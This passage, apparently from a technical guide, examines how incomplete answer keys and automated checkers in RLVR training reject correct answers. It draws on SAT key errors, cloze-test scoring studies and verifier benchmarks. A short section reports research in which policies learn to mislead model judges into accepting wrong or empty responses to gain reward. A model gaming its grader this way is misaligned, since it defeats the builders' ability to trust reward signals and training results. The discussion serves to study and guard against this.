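ETS accepted five and changed almost 250,000 scores in early 1981, at a cost of $110,000. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reports that Lawrence Denenberg, a doctoral student in applied mathematics, then showed that eight was also correct if one pyramid goes inside the other, which nothing in the question ruled out. An ETS spokesman agreed that the answer was right but refused to give credit for it, saying the test was for general students, not mathematicians. ETS knowingly kept a false negative, for the defensible reason that few test-takers were likely to have reasoned that way.

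In *Pyramid Power*, Wainer (1981) examined the responses of almost all 830,000 students and concluded that even a detailed analysis of them would not have revealed the original mistake. Such analyses typically flag an item when students who do well on the rest of the test get it wrong. They reveal little when strong students follow the same mistaken reasoning as the examiner, just as counting popular answers would not reveal that "strawberry" is wrong in the berry example.

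An SAT item from the same month had a correct answer that was missing from the key. It asked which row of numbers contained the square of one integer and the cube of a different integer. The keyed answer was the row with 9 and 8, which are 3² and 2³. Michael Galligan, a 17-year-old in New York, noticed that the row with 4 and 8 was also correct, because 4 is (−2)² and 8 is 2³. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* reports that ETS rescored the item, which raised 20,000 of 87,000 scores in New York State and earned 40 to 50 more students a state scholarship. Writing "positive integer" in the question would have prevented the dispute.

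The May 1982 SAT included a question about how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The answer key listed 3, the number of turns the small circle would make rolling along a straight line as long as the large circle's circumference. But following the curve adds one more turn, so the correct answer is 4, and none of the five options was 4. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) reports that three New York high-school students found the error independently. The College Board rescored 300,000 tests without the question.

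Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983), in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, studied the responses of more than 100,000 test-takers and ran two small experiments with a physical model of the circles. They found that the question was arguably ambiguous because it gave no frame of reference. The small circle turns four times as seen from above the page, but only three times relative to the line joining the two centers. Almost nobody noticed the ambiguity, so an examiner would have learned very little by asking test-takers whether the question was clear.

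An item on the May 2019 SAT is the closest parallel to a training key, because students had to write in their own answer. It showed 50 whole numbers grouped into a bar chart and asked for a possible median. With 50 values, the median is the average of the 25th and 26th, and both were in a bar that covered the numbers from 10 to 14. The key accepted only 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Its writers had assumed that the two middle values were the same, but they could also be 12 and 13, which would make the median 12.5.

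Compass Prep's *How A Compass Student Raised 50,000 SAT Scores* (2019) tells how a tutor and a student in San Francisco found a mistake in the answer key the day after scores came out. When the tutor saw that 12.5 had been marked wrong, they first asked themselves what they had missed. Within days, the College Board confirmed the error, raised the affected scores and told students that the original key had not included all the correct answers. The College Board did not publish the number affected, which Compass guesses was between 25,000 and 50,000.

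Stating the rule for correct answers would have prevented this error. The correct answers are half the sum of any two whole numbers from 10 to 14, and a short program can use that rule to list all nine. The writers listed only five because they had worked out examples instead of the rule. When a rule can generate the answers, a builder can use both the rule and the full list.

### Checks that a training run lacks

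Exams go through many checks before and after students take them. ETS tried out new questions in an unscored section of the SAT, according to the writer David Owen, and The Harvard Crimson reported that staff inspected each question at least 30 times over 18 months. In Britain, team leaders re-mark samples of their examiners' work, and senior examiners can revise a mark scheme after seeing real answers. The College Board now has a form, *Test Questions Error or Ambiguity*, on which test-takers can report a question with several correct answers or none.

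Errors still get through. Math Lair notes that the pyramid item had already appeared on an SAT in 1979 without anyone correcting the key. The College Board's form accepts reports only within four days of the test, but the tutor found the 2019 error two weeks after the test. Publishing the questions with their accepted answers exposed that error. Math Lair likewise credits the discovery of both 1980 errors to a New York law that let test-takers see the questions and the key.

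A training run has none of these safeguards unless someone builds them. Lowen could argue with ETS because he still believed the answer was five after it was marked wrong. But a policy penalized for answering "echidna" gives that answer less often, so the evidence that the key is incomplete may disappear before anyone looks for it.

A builder can copy the pretest by sampling responses before training and reading the ones that don't match the key. To copy the marker meeting, two people can grade the same sample separately, discuss their disagreements and amend the key. An appeals process requires the run to save rejected responses, with their reasoning, so that a person can review recurring answers. The reviewer should judge the argument for an answer and not just how often it appears, because a common rejected answer may be a common mistake. Review also has to continue during training, since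 the policy changes and can start giving answers that didn't appear in the pretest.

Nobody can do this by hand for hundreds of thousands of questions, but people can do it for a sample from each source. A sample should be enough to reveal faults that affect many items from the same source, such as the missing alternatives in converted multiple-choice questions.

### Rewriting the berry question

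The berry question from the previous section asks for a fruit that botanists class as a berry, and its key contains only "banana". The procedure starts with what the builder wants to test, which here might be whether the model can tell a botanical berry from a fruit that only has "berry" in its name. The original question is a poor test of this because a model can memorize that bananas are berries.

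In the desired outcome space, a strong response names any fruit that meets the botanical definition of a berry, including less obvious ones such as the persimmon. A weak response is "strawberry" or "raspberry". Too many plants bear berries for the key to list them all, so it needs a rule. A first draft might define a berry as a fleshy fruit that has no stone and grows from a single ovary, the part of a flower that contains the future seeds.

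A second reader tests the draft against likely responses and can't tell how to grade two of them, apple and avocado. The core of an apple grows from a single ovary and has no stone, but most of the apple's flesh grows from other parts of the flower, and botanists don't class it as a berry. What cooks call an avocado's stone is a large seed, and botanists usually class the avocado as a berry. The rule therefore has to specify where the flesh comes from and what counts as a stone.

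The rewritten question could read: "In botany, a berry is a fruit whose flesh develops from a single ovary, with no hard layer of the fruit around its seeds. Give the common English name of one fruit that meets this definition." The new key has several parts.

| Part of the key | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Rule | Score 1 for a fruit that meets the definition in the question, and 0 otherwise |
| Examples to accept | Banana, tomato, grape, orange, avocado, eggplant (also "aubergine") |
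| Examples to reject | Strawberry, raspberry, cherry, apple |
| More than one fruit | Score 1 only if every fruit named meets the definition |
| Fruit not listed | Apply the rule, then record the decision for review |

Putting the definition in the question makes clear which sense of "berry" applies, but the question then no longer tests recall of the definition. A builder who wants to test recall can put the definition only in the key.

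The new key reverses the update for the previous section's group of eight berry answers. The six correct responses now all score 1 and get an advantage of +0.58 each, while the two wrong answers, both "strawberry", get −1.73 each.

This key is close to a rubric and needs a grader that can apply the rule to fruits it doesn't list. A language model could serve as the grader, but it may make the common mistake of counting strawberries as berries, so the key lists the most tempting wrong answers. If only string matching is available, the builder can instead ask whether a strawberry, raspberry, cherry or tomato meets the definition. The one-word key "tomato" is then complete, but a random guess is right one time in four, and the model being tested no longer has to come up with its own example of a berry.

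## What students learn from being marked against a key

Language teachers have long used one-answer keys for questions that have several right answers. In a *cloze test*, the examiner deletes words from a passage and the test-taker fills the gaps. In the sentence "The customer wants to return a torn ____", the words "shirt", "jacket" and "dress" all fit. Exact-word scoring accepts only the deleted word, while acceptable-word scoring accepts any word that fits the grammar and the meaning.

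The best evidence for a strict key comes from cloze tests, where accepting only the exact missing word ranks people in nearly the same order as accepting any suitable word. Flynn (2006), in *SEMAC and Exact Scoring Correlations in Cloze Tests*, cites two comparisons from 1974. Stubbs and Tucker found a correlation of .97 between the two scores, and Irvine and colleagues found .94. Laing (1988), in *Cloze procedure*, gave 92 college students tests made of two 50-gap passages and found .92. The rank correlation was still .84 when 158 Japanese learners of English took a test designed to invite alternative answers.

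Laing also found that scores on different passages correlated at only .53 to .74, so changing the passage altered the ranking more than changing the scoring method did. A teacher who only wants to sort students into classes can reasonably skip listing alternative answers.

### Why the rankings agree

Many gaps have only one good answer. Flynn cites a study in which Lado gave native speakers a 50-gap test, and on 41 of the gaps nobody offered an acceptable alternative to the author's word. For such a test, a key that lists only the author's words is nearly complete.

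Flynn tested this explanation with two 26-gap tests made from the same textbook. In the "closed" test few words fitted each gap, and in the "open" test many did. Five classes of Japanese university students took one test or the other, as did a few fluent speakers who taught English.

| Who took which test | Average exact score | Average acceptable score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, closed (3 classes) | 9.7 to 10.3 | 11.3 to 12.1 | .84 to .93 |
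| Students, open (2 classes) | 1.1 | 11.1 to 11.2 | .46 and .77 |
| Fluent speakers, open (8 people) | 7.1 | 25.3 | .42 |

The figures are rough, because no class had more than 24 students and exact scores on the open test ranged only from 0 to 4, which leaves little variation for a correlation to measure. But the figures fit the explanation that the two methods agree best when there are few alternatives to reject.

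Finding the author's word is also partly a test of English. On 20 of the 26 open gaps, the author's own word made up a larger share of the fluent speakers' acceptable answers than of the students'. Six of the eight fluent speakers completed "Oh, how ____" with "nice", although many other adjectives would do. People who know which words usually go together are more likely to match the key, so a strict key can still rank people sensibly when it rejects many good answers.

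Brown (2002), in *Do Cloze Tests Work?*, examined what else changes when scoring becomes more generous. Each of the 336 students in Japan took one of five 30-gap versions of the same passage. Three native speakers listed acceptable words beforehand. During scoring, they added a new word if two of them agreed on it, then rechecked the tests they had already scored.

For the 143 stronger students, the average score rose on every version, in one case from 9.6 to 14.8. Their scores also spread out more, and the number of gaps nobody got right fell from 41 to 24 out of 150. Reliability, a measure of how consistently the gaps rank the same people, rose on four of the five versions. For the 193 weaker students, averages rose by less than one point and reliability fell on all five. A longer key evidently matters most for people who know enough to give the answers it adds. If the same is true of models,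 a strict key will reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

### Ranking people and rewarding answers

A key can reject many correct answers even when exact scores correlate highly with acceptable scores. If every student's exact score were half their acceptable score, the correlation would be 1, but the key would reject half of all correct answers. On Flynn's open test, exact scoring rejected 72% of the fluent speakers' acceptable words. One gap was in a complaint about mechanics who ____ that a car needs no repair. The original word was "insist", but none of the eight speakers wrote it. Seven gave another acceptable word, most often "say".

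Teachers can tolerate a few marks lost on correct answers missing from the key because they compare people's total scores across all the gaps. RLVR rewards each answer separately, so it can push a policy away from correct answers such as "say" and "echidna".

The correlations also come from people who had not been trained to match the exact words, and Brown's students knew that their scores would not count toward their grades. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardized testing, warned in 1951 that continued use of a test would weaken its correlation with the wider abilities it stands for, because teachers would make the tested behavior their real goal (recounted in Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*). Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, therefore argue that traditional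 methods of validating a test are inadequate for judging gains made under pressure.

Koretz describes two ways scores can rise faster than ability. Teachers can move time from the untested parts of a subject to the tested parts, which he calls *reallocation*. They can also *coach* pupils in incidental features of the test. One test-preparation book advised pupils in Massachusetts to memorize the most common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who does this may give the right answer without being able to use the theorem.

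In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer measured effects of this kind in a randomized trial of 100 Kenyan primary schools. In 50 of them, teachers could win prizes worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary if their pupils did well on government exams. Scores rose on those exams, but the estimated gains on separate exams that did not affect the prizes were small and statistically insignificant. Pupils gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones, which suggests that they had learned techniques such as guessing instead of leaving a blank. Teachers held more preparation sessions, but they were no more likely than teachers in the other 50 schools to turn up for work or set homework.

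*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the general claim that high stakes inflate scores. It attributes inflation to lax test security and argues that the studies behind the claim left out other variables. The Kenyan trial is less open to this objection because the schools eligible for prizes were chosen at random. But the trial shows only that the gains were narrow, and it didn't require pupils to write anything false.

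### Students who study the examiner

Some students try to find out what the examiner wants. In *Up to the Mark* (1974), Miller and Parlett studied 30 law students at the University of Edinburgh who were preparing for their final exams. Joughin (2010), in *The hidden curriculum revisited*, a critical review of such research, says they sorted the students into three groups using interviews, questionnaires, observation and documents. Five were *cue-seekers*, who sought out staff to learn their interests and what the exam would probably cover. Eleven were *cue-conscious*, who noticed hints but did not look for them. The other 14 were *cue-deaf* and simply worked hard.

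Gibbs, in *53 Powerful Ideas All Teachers Should Know About*, adds that cue-seekers would take a teacher for a beer in the hope of a hint, or try to find out which theorist the teacher favored. Gibbs says the cue-seekers earned Firsts, the top class of degree, and the cue-deaf did much less well, but gives no figures. Even if the difference was large, five cue-seekers are too few to show that cue-seeking worked. Stronger students may also have felt more comfortable approaching staff.

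Joughin points out that nobody has replicated the study, which covered one small class at an elite university. Joughin also objects that writers cite it as evidence that students tend to seek or notice cues, although the cue-deaf were the largest group. That objection is a little harsh, since 16 of the 30 students sought or noticed cues, though only five of them sought them.

Other Edinburgh students relied on past papers. Gibbs describes how they might notice that the exam required answers to four questions out of eight, on a course with eight main topics, and then drop half the course. Here the students themselves do the reallocation. A student who writes only about the examiner's favorite theorist has also narrowed what they cover, but may believe everything they write.

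Joughin cites a review of 36 studies in which Struyven and colleagues concluded that poor assessment encourages superficial study, but that changing the questions may not be enough to produce deep study.

### The age of the captain

Schoolchildren sometimes answer a question that has no answer. In *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* (1979), the primary-school team at IREM de Grenoble told 97 French pupils aged about seven to nine that a boat was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them used the numbers to produce an age.

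The team then gave similar problems to 289 pupils in 13 classes and asked them what they thought of the problem.

| Response | Pupils aged about 7 to 9 | Pupils aged about 9 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without expressing doubt | 127 | 23 |
| Answered but expressed doubt | 16 | 13 |
| Said there was no way to answer | 20 | 74 |
| Estimated an age without using the numbers | 0 | 5 |
| Left the page blank | 8 | 3 |
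| Total | 171 | 118 |

Some pupils cared whether their answer was plausible. One pupil, asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs, rejected 130 and 120 as too big and settled on 125 ÷ 5 = 25. In a class of 28, nine pupils declined to work out the captain's age but gave an age for a teacher whose classroom had seven rows of four tables. Seven times four is 28, a believable age for a teacher.

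Guy Brousseau, a French researcher in mathematics education, used the term *didactic contract* for the mostly unspoken expectations between a teacher and a class. Pupils may expect, for example, that every problem has an answer and that they can calculate it from the numbers on the page. These expectations hold for almost every exercise, so pupils have little reason to check whether the numbers are relevant.

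The Grenoble experiment fits that account but does not test it, because it had no comparison group of pupils who knew that some problems might have no answer. The age difference also complicates the idea that marking causes the habit. The older pupils had done marked exercises for more years, yet 31% of them gave a calculated answer, compared with 84% of the younger ones. But the older pupils had also had more time to learn when a calculation makes sense.

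A school in Nanchong, in southwest China, later put the captain question in a test for fifth-graders. Wu reports in *26 sheep + 10 goats = a lot of flak* that the education authorities defended it as a test of critical thinking. One pupil answered that the captain should be at least 18. That is a sensible inference from what the pupil knew about the world, but a marker using a key that contained only "There is not enough information" would reject it.

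### Preferred answers and false answers

The human evidence mostly shows students learning what an examiner prefers, which is different from learning to give answers they believe are false. Edinburgh students chose topics that were likely to come up, and Kenyan pupils improved mainly on the kind of exam that earned prizes. The captain experiments come closer to showing the second kind of learning, because many pupils gave answers they had no grounds for. But the pupils did not know the captain's age, and the Grenoble team could not tell how many believed their own answers.

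One child clearly gave an answer that the child knew was false. The problem was "You have 10 red pencils in your left pocket. How old are you?", and the child answered 20. When the adult pointed out that the child knew this was wrong, the child agreed, but blamed the adult for not supplying the right numbers. This shows that a pupil can treat the expected answer as separate from the true one, but not how many pupils do.

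The comparison with model training is strongest for the incentive. If a grader gives no credit for "There is no way to know", a policy has the same incentive to produce a number that the French pupils may have thought they had. A policy can't meet the examiner socially, but it receives thousands of rewards based on keys from the same source, and it can learn the source's habits from them, much as students do from past papers. The incentive is also more direct than in Kenya, where the prizes went to teachers and could affect pupils only through what the teachers did.

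The comparison is weaker for belief. A student can write what the examiner wants and still believe something else. Students also have reasons to learn that don't depend on marks, which may be why so many of the Edinburgh law students ignored the hints. RLVR changes the same network that produces the model's answers to other questions, and its reward has no term for truth. The effect of RLVR also doesn't have to fade when the rewards stop. In Kenya, Glewwe and colleagues found that gains on the prize formula did not outlast the program, but a model keeps its trained weights until somebody changes them.

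None of these studies trained people against an incomplete key and then checked what they believed. A cloze experiment could do this by having two groups of learners practice on the same passages, one with feedback that accepted only the original words and the other with feedback that accepted any suitable word. Both groups would then list every word they thought could fill each gap in a new passage. If the first group used fewer different words when filling gaps but still listed the alternatives, it would have learned only what the examiner prefers. If it left out good words that the second group listed, the key would have changed the first group's idea of what is correct.

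## Choosing how to compare an answer with the key

A teacher who accepts any suitable word in a cloze test judges the word itself, but a checker only compares a response with the key. Three examples show how the six common ways of making this comparison differ. In each, the model's answer is correct but doesn't match the key exactly: it answers "1/2" where the key has "0.5", "duck-billed platypus" where the key has "platypus", and "echidna" where the key has "platypus".

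The table shows what each method does with them when it works as intended.

| Method | "1/2" for "0.5" | "Duck-billed platypus" for "platypus" | "Echidna" for "platypus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Normalization rules | Accepts if a rule converts fractions | Accepts if the rules include this alias | Rejects |
| Symbolic mathematics | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
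| Trained checker model | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| General model as judge | Accepts | Accepts | Depends on its instructions and knowledge |
| Rule first, then a model | Accepts (the rule) | Accepts (the model) | Depends on the model |

A better checker can fix the first two rejections, but even a perfect equivalence checker would reject "echidna". Only a model that does more than test equivalence might accept it.

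### Comparing text

Exact match accepts a response only if it has the same characters as the reference answer. It is fast and predictable, but it rejects "Platypus" when the key has "platypus". Builders therefore often normalize both answers first, for example by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation and articles. Each further rule handles one kind of difference, such as converting fractions to decimals so that "1/2" matches "0.5", but rules like these don't match "duck-billed platypus" to "platypus". A looser rule could accept any answer that contains the word "platypus", but it would also accept "any mammal except the platypus", so it is safer to add "duck-billed platypus" to the key as an alias.

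Researchers who evaluate question-answering systems worked on this problem before the term RLVR was coined. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, added aliases from a knowledge base to the keys of three question sets, which raised exact-match scores on all of them. Bulian and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto*, collected more than 23,000 human judgments of whether an answer was equivalent to or better than the reference, and trained a small language model to imitate them. Kamalloo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked systems' answers by hand and attributed more than half of string matching's failures to answers that meant the same as the reference.

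### Comparing mathematical expressions

A symbolic checker reads both answers as mathematics and tests whether they are equal, for example by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. If the key is "0.5", it accepts "1/2" because 1/2 − 0.5 = 0. It can't simplify the name of an animal, so it treats "duck-billed platypus" and "platypus" as different.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often rule-based checkers miss a match. It tested three popular programs, one that mainly compares strings and two that also interpret mathematical notation, on questions from four mathematics collections and one general-science collection covering subjects such as physics and finance. A checker's *precision* is the share of the answers it accepts that really match the key, and its *recall* is the share of matching answers that it accepts.

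In mathematics, all three programs had a precision of at least 0.99, so an accepted answer was almost certain to match. Their average recall was 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93, so they rejected between 7% and 14% of matching answers. In general science, precision was still at least 0.98, but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, and even the best program rejected 42% of matching answers.

A rule could prevent some of the misses, but only if somebody thinks of the case first. One question asked for an angle, and the model answered "45°" where the key had "π/4", which is the same angle. A rule could convert degrees to radians, but the next miss may involve other units, such as hours and minutes. Recall also fell as the models that wrote the answers became stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers the rules are more likely to misjudge. Similarly, in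 Brown's cloze tests, acceptable-word scoring helped the stronger students most.

These figures cover only differences in wording. GPT-4o decided which answers matched, and it was instructed to judge only whether an answer was equivalent to the reference. Two people who followed the same instructions agreed closely with its judgments. Under those instructions, the answer "echidna" does not match the reference "platypus", so a checker loses no recall by rejecting "echidna".

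A symbolic checker's settings also affect which correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same equivalent rewrites. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, one of the programs that Huang and colleagues tested, can make mistakes on problems with several answers. It adds that parsing the reference answer can change the expression, so that the checker compares the response with a different expression from the one in the key.

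### Using a language model as the checker

Developers can train a small model specifically to compare answers. Huang and colleagues tested several such models on hard cases, the answers that Math-Verify had failed to accept. An ordinary reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters found 49% of the answers that matched the key, with a precision of 0.68. A checker of the same size, which Ma and colleagues trained for *General-Reasoner*, found 86% with a precision of 0.90.

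A general model can do the same job with only a prompt. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared rules, trained checkers and general models on 1,000 questions. Each question had one correct and one incorrect response, so a checker that rejected everything would score 50%. At least two people checked each label. The table shows the accuracy of four checkers for each type of answer.

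| Checker | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Short text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 86% | 76% | 55% | 52% |
| xVerify-3B (trained checker) | 90% | 86% | 95% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large general model) | 98% | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (small general model) | 44% | 41% | 38% | 54% |

Math-Verify is a reasonable choice for numbers but nearly useless for short text. The large general model is the most accurate on all four types, while the smallest one does worse than chance on three of them. The main argument for a small trained checker is that it uses less compute. A training run has to grade every response, and Yan and colleagues note that a judge that writes out its reasoning can use about as much compute as the policy itself.

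Even good judges tended to reject lists of values in a different order from the reference, and equivalent formulas that weren't simplified. Yan and colleagues also built a harder test from 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had disagreed. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on it and gpt-oss-120b 87.9%. But 709 of the responses were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. A builder comparing checkers on a sample like this should look at recall as well as accuracy.

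Rules and models can also work in sequence, with the model grading only the responses that the rule rejects. Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model in this way. On the four mathematics collections, average recall was 0.93 for the rule alone, 0.96 for the combination, and only 0.76 for the model alone, because small models can overthink easy comparisons. Average precision fell from 0.99 with the rule alone to 0.98 with the combination.

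That small gain in recall improved the results of training. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward, and it averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests with the combination and 55.0 with the rule alone. Training with the combination took about 26% longer. For general-science questions, where the rule misses far more correct answers, they used the checker from *General-Reasoner* as the second stage. The trained model scored 45.0 on a graduate-level science test, compared with 41.4 under the rule alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model checker matters most when the answers are hard to verify.

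Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is not enough to choose a checker for training. Model judges can be misled into accepting empty or wrong responses, and a policy that learns how to mislead them can earn more reward while its accuracy falls. Huang and colleagues found that models that output only a verdict were much harder to mislead than most models that wrote out their reasoning first. They trained a policy with one of the verdict-only models, xVerify-3B, as the second stage and saw no such failure.

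In a sequence of this kind, the rule accepts "1/2", so that answer never reaches the model. "Duck-billed platypus", "echidna" and "kangaroo" all reach it, and whether the model treats "echidna" the same as "kangaroo" depends on its instructions.

### Following the reference or using knowledge

A grader can accept "echidna" if somebody adds it to the key or if the judge recognizes it as correct. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) show how much a longer key can raise scores with the same judge. They used 1,832 real search questions, more than half of them ambiguous. One is about the female singer on "Gimme Shelter", who is Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on the tour. The judge marked 59.1% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers correct when the key held the answer to one randomly chosen reading of each question, and 75.6% when it held the answers to every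 reading.

The comparison with "echidna" is imperfect because each singer is right under only one reading of the question, while "echidna" and "platypus" both answer the same question.

The alternative is to let the judge use its own knowledge, and the prompt has to specify whether this is allowed. Yan and colleagues' prompt forbids it, instructing the judge only to compare the answer with the reference, not to work out whether the answer is correct. If the key is "platypus", a judge that follows this instruction will accept "duck-billed platypus" and reject "echidna". It will also accept "anteater" if that is the answer in the key.

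Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judge models follow a reference that contradicts their knowledge. They gave 13 models questions from NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). For each question, they also created a false reference, either by taking a random answer of the same type from another question or by having GPT-5 write a plausible mistake. Each model graded a response with the true answer and a response with the false answer against both the true and the false reference.

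Suppose the false reference for the egg-laying question is "kangaroo". A judge that follows it should accept "kangaroo" and reject "platypus". Lee and colleagues count a verdict as accurate if it agrees with whichever reference the judge received. Their metric, the *reference-polarity accuracy gap*, is the judge's accuracy with true references minus its accuracy with false ones. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero.

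The table gives the results for three judges. Each range covers all four datasets and both kinds of false reference.

| Judge | Accuracy gap | Accepts a false answer that matches the false reference | Accepts the true answer despite the false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.4 to 48.7 points | 14% to 80% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.3 to 57.6 points | 47% to 100% | 8% to 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0 to 2.8 points | 98.5% to 100% | 0.7% to 8% |

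Lee and colleagues call ignoring the reference a failure, and for their purpose it is, because someone who changes a key expects the grades to change with it. But a reward is meant to teach the policy correct answers. If the key to the berry question lists "strawberry", a judge that rejects "strawberry" withholds a reward for a false answer. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched a false reference. GPT-5 almost always accepted them, so a policy trained with GPT-5 as the judge could learn nearly every consistent mistake in the key.

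Accepting a correct answer when the reference is false is harder for the judge, because the answer contradicts the reference. GPT-4o rarely accepted such answers. When it treated the reference as wrong, it usually rejected both responses, the false one because it was false and the true one because it did not match. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted true answers more often. On the science questions, it accepted them 77% of the time when the false reference was random and 59% when it was plausible. Some of this was leniency, since it also accepted 15% of the random false answers and 31% of the plausible ones when the reference was true. But it accepted true answers far more often than false ones, so its knowledge evidently affected its judgments.

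The experiment doesn't show how a judge would grade "echidna". Lee and colleagues' replacement references were false, which gave a knowledgeable judge a reason to distrust them. "Platypus" is correct, so the judge has no such reason and must recognize that a different answer can also be right. A prompt can tell the judge to accept any response that matches the reference or is another correct answer to the question. Neither VerifyBench, which excluded open-ended questions, nor the swapped-reference experiment measured how well judges follow such an instruction.

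### How a judge's knowledge changes the reward

Earlier, the expected reward for an answer y was k(y), the probability that the writer stored it. A model judge adds two more probabilities. Write m(y) for the chance that the judge accepts y when it is the stored answer, and a(y) for the chance that the judge accepts y when the key holds something else. The expected reward becomes

E[reward for y] = k(y) × m(y) + (1 − k(y)) × a(y)

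A judge that always follows the reference has m(y) = 1 and a(y) = 0, so k(y) is unchanged. In the berry example, the false answer "strawberry" then earns 0.4, more than the 0.3 for "banana".

A judge with some knowledge can make the true answer, "banana", earn more reward than "strawberry", even if the judge is sometimes wrong and the key contains "strawberry" 40% of the time and "banana" only 30%. If the judge rejects "strawberry" more than a quarter of the time when the key contains it, the reward for "strawberry" drops below 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, which is the reward for "banana". If the judge instead accepts every answer that matches the key, but also accepts "banana" more than one time in seven when the key contains another fruit, the reward for "banana" rises above 0.3 + 0.7/7 = 0.4, which is the reward for "strawberry".

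If a judge shares the popular misconception that strawberries are berries, it will accept "strawberry" even when the key lists "banana", so the false answer earns reward more often than under exact match. The policy then learns to predict what the judge will accept instead of what is in the key. Lee and colleagues kept only plausible mistakes that none of their 13 judges accepted as true, so their results can't show how judges treat a misconception they share with the people who write keys.

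Judges also do badly when they lack the knowledge to grade an answer. In *VerifyBench*, removing the reference from the prompt lowered the accuracy of 11 out of 12 general models by 6 to 19 points. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Before You Judge* that judges without a reference mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that 11 judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the true share. On grade-school mathematics, the excess was only 1 to 7 points. Letting a judge overrule the key on hard questions is therefore likely to produce many more false positives.

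Outdated knowledge can be as harmful as missing knowledge. If someone breaks a decades-old record after the judge's training ends, the judge will be wrong to overrule an up-to-date key. Lee and colleagues found that judges were more willing to follow the reference on facts that change quickly, probably because they were less confident about them. Facts that were stable for years and changed recently are more dangerous, since the judge may be confident of the old answer. Relying on the judge's knowledge is also a mistake when the question asks what a particular document says or what would follow from an invented premise, because the correct answer may differ from what is true in the world.

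The prompt alone does not guarantee that a judge will follow the reference or accept valid alternatives to it. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely only on the reference, its gap on science questions with random false references fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points, which is still large. Asking it to reason before grading raised the gap to 66.2 points. With plausible false references, the same request lowered the gap from 22.0 to 17.8. Before training, a builder can test the chosen judge on a small set of questions that includes some false references and some valid alternatives.

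### Matching the checker to the question

Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they have both high precision and high recall, and a rule followed by a model elsewhere. That advice covers differences of wording, but for questions with several correct answers, the builder also has to decide whether the judge may accept answers that aren't in the key. Allowing this makes sense where the key is probably incomplete and the judge probably knows the subject, but not where the key is more reliable than the judge.

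| Kind of question | Suitable checker | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with a fixed answer format | Exact match after normalization | The program extracts the wrong letter |
| A number or formula | Symbolic mathematics, then a model for what it rejects | Unusual units or notation |
| A name or phrase with one correct answer | A list of aliases, then a model that follows only the reference | The key is wrong |
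| Several correct answers that a person or program can list | The full list, then a model that compares responses with every entry | The list omits an answer |
| Too many correct answers to list | A capable model with a written rule (a simple rubric), examples and permission to use its knowledge | The model shares a common mistake or accepts too much |
| A recent fact, or an answer that depends on a supplied text | A model that follows only the reference | The key is out of date, or the model ignores it |

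## Counting the correct answers a key rejects

Published error rates for a checker are a poor guide to how many correct answers it will reject in a particular training run, because that number also depends on the questions, the answer key and the policy. A builder can estimate the number directly by having people who know the subject judge some of the responses that scored 0.

### Auditing rejected responses

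The builder first has the untrained policy answer the training questions and grades the responses exactly as the training run would, then draws a random sample of the rejected ones. Reading only the most common rejected answers might turn up "echidna", but it wouldn't show how often rejected answers are correct.

Reviewers then decide whether each answer is correct without seeing the key, because it might influence them. Kamalloo and colleagues used this method on 1,490 answers from 12 question-answering systems. Two reviewers saw only the question and the answer, and could use a search engine. They disagreed on 13.6% of answers, and a third person settled those. Most disagreements were over questions that were ambiguous, asked for one item from a list or had answers that change over time. Reviewers are therefore least reliable on questions whose keys are most likely to be incomplete.

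The sample should include some accepted responses too, so that reviewers can't assume that the grader rejected everything they see.

Once the reviewers have recorded their judgments, they look at the key and sort the wrongly rejected responses by whether the answer was worded differently from the key, was missing from the key or was rejected because the key is wrong. Of the 38 such responses in the example below, 21 might be rewordings, 13 missing answers and 4 the result of a wrong key. A better checker would then fix only the 21 rewordings, slightly more than half.

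Reviewers also need a rule for answers that mix correct and incorrect items. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) treats a list of European cities as invalid if it includes a city outside Europe. Questions with no definite answer belong in a separate category, because no response to them is clearly a false negative.

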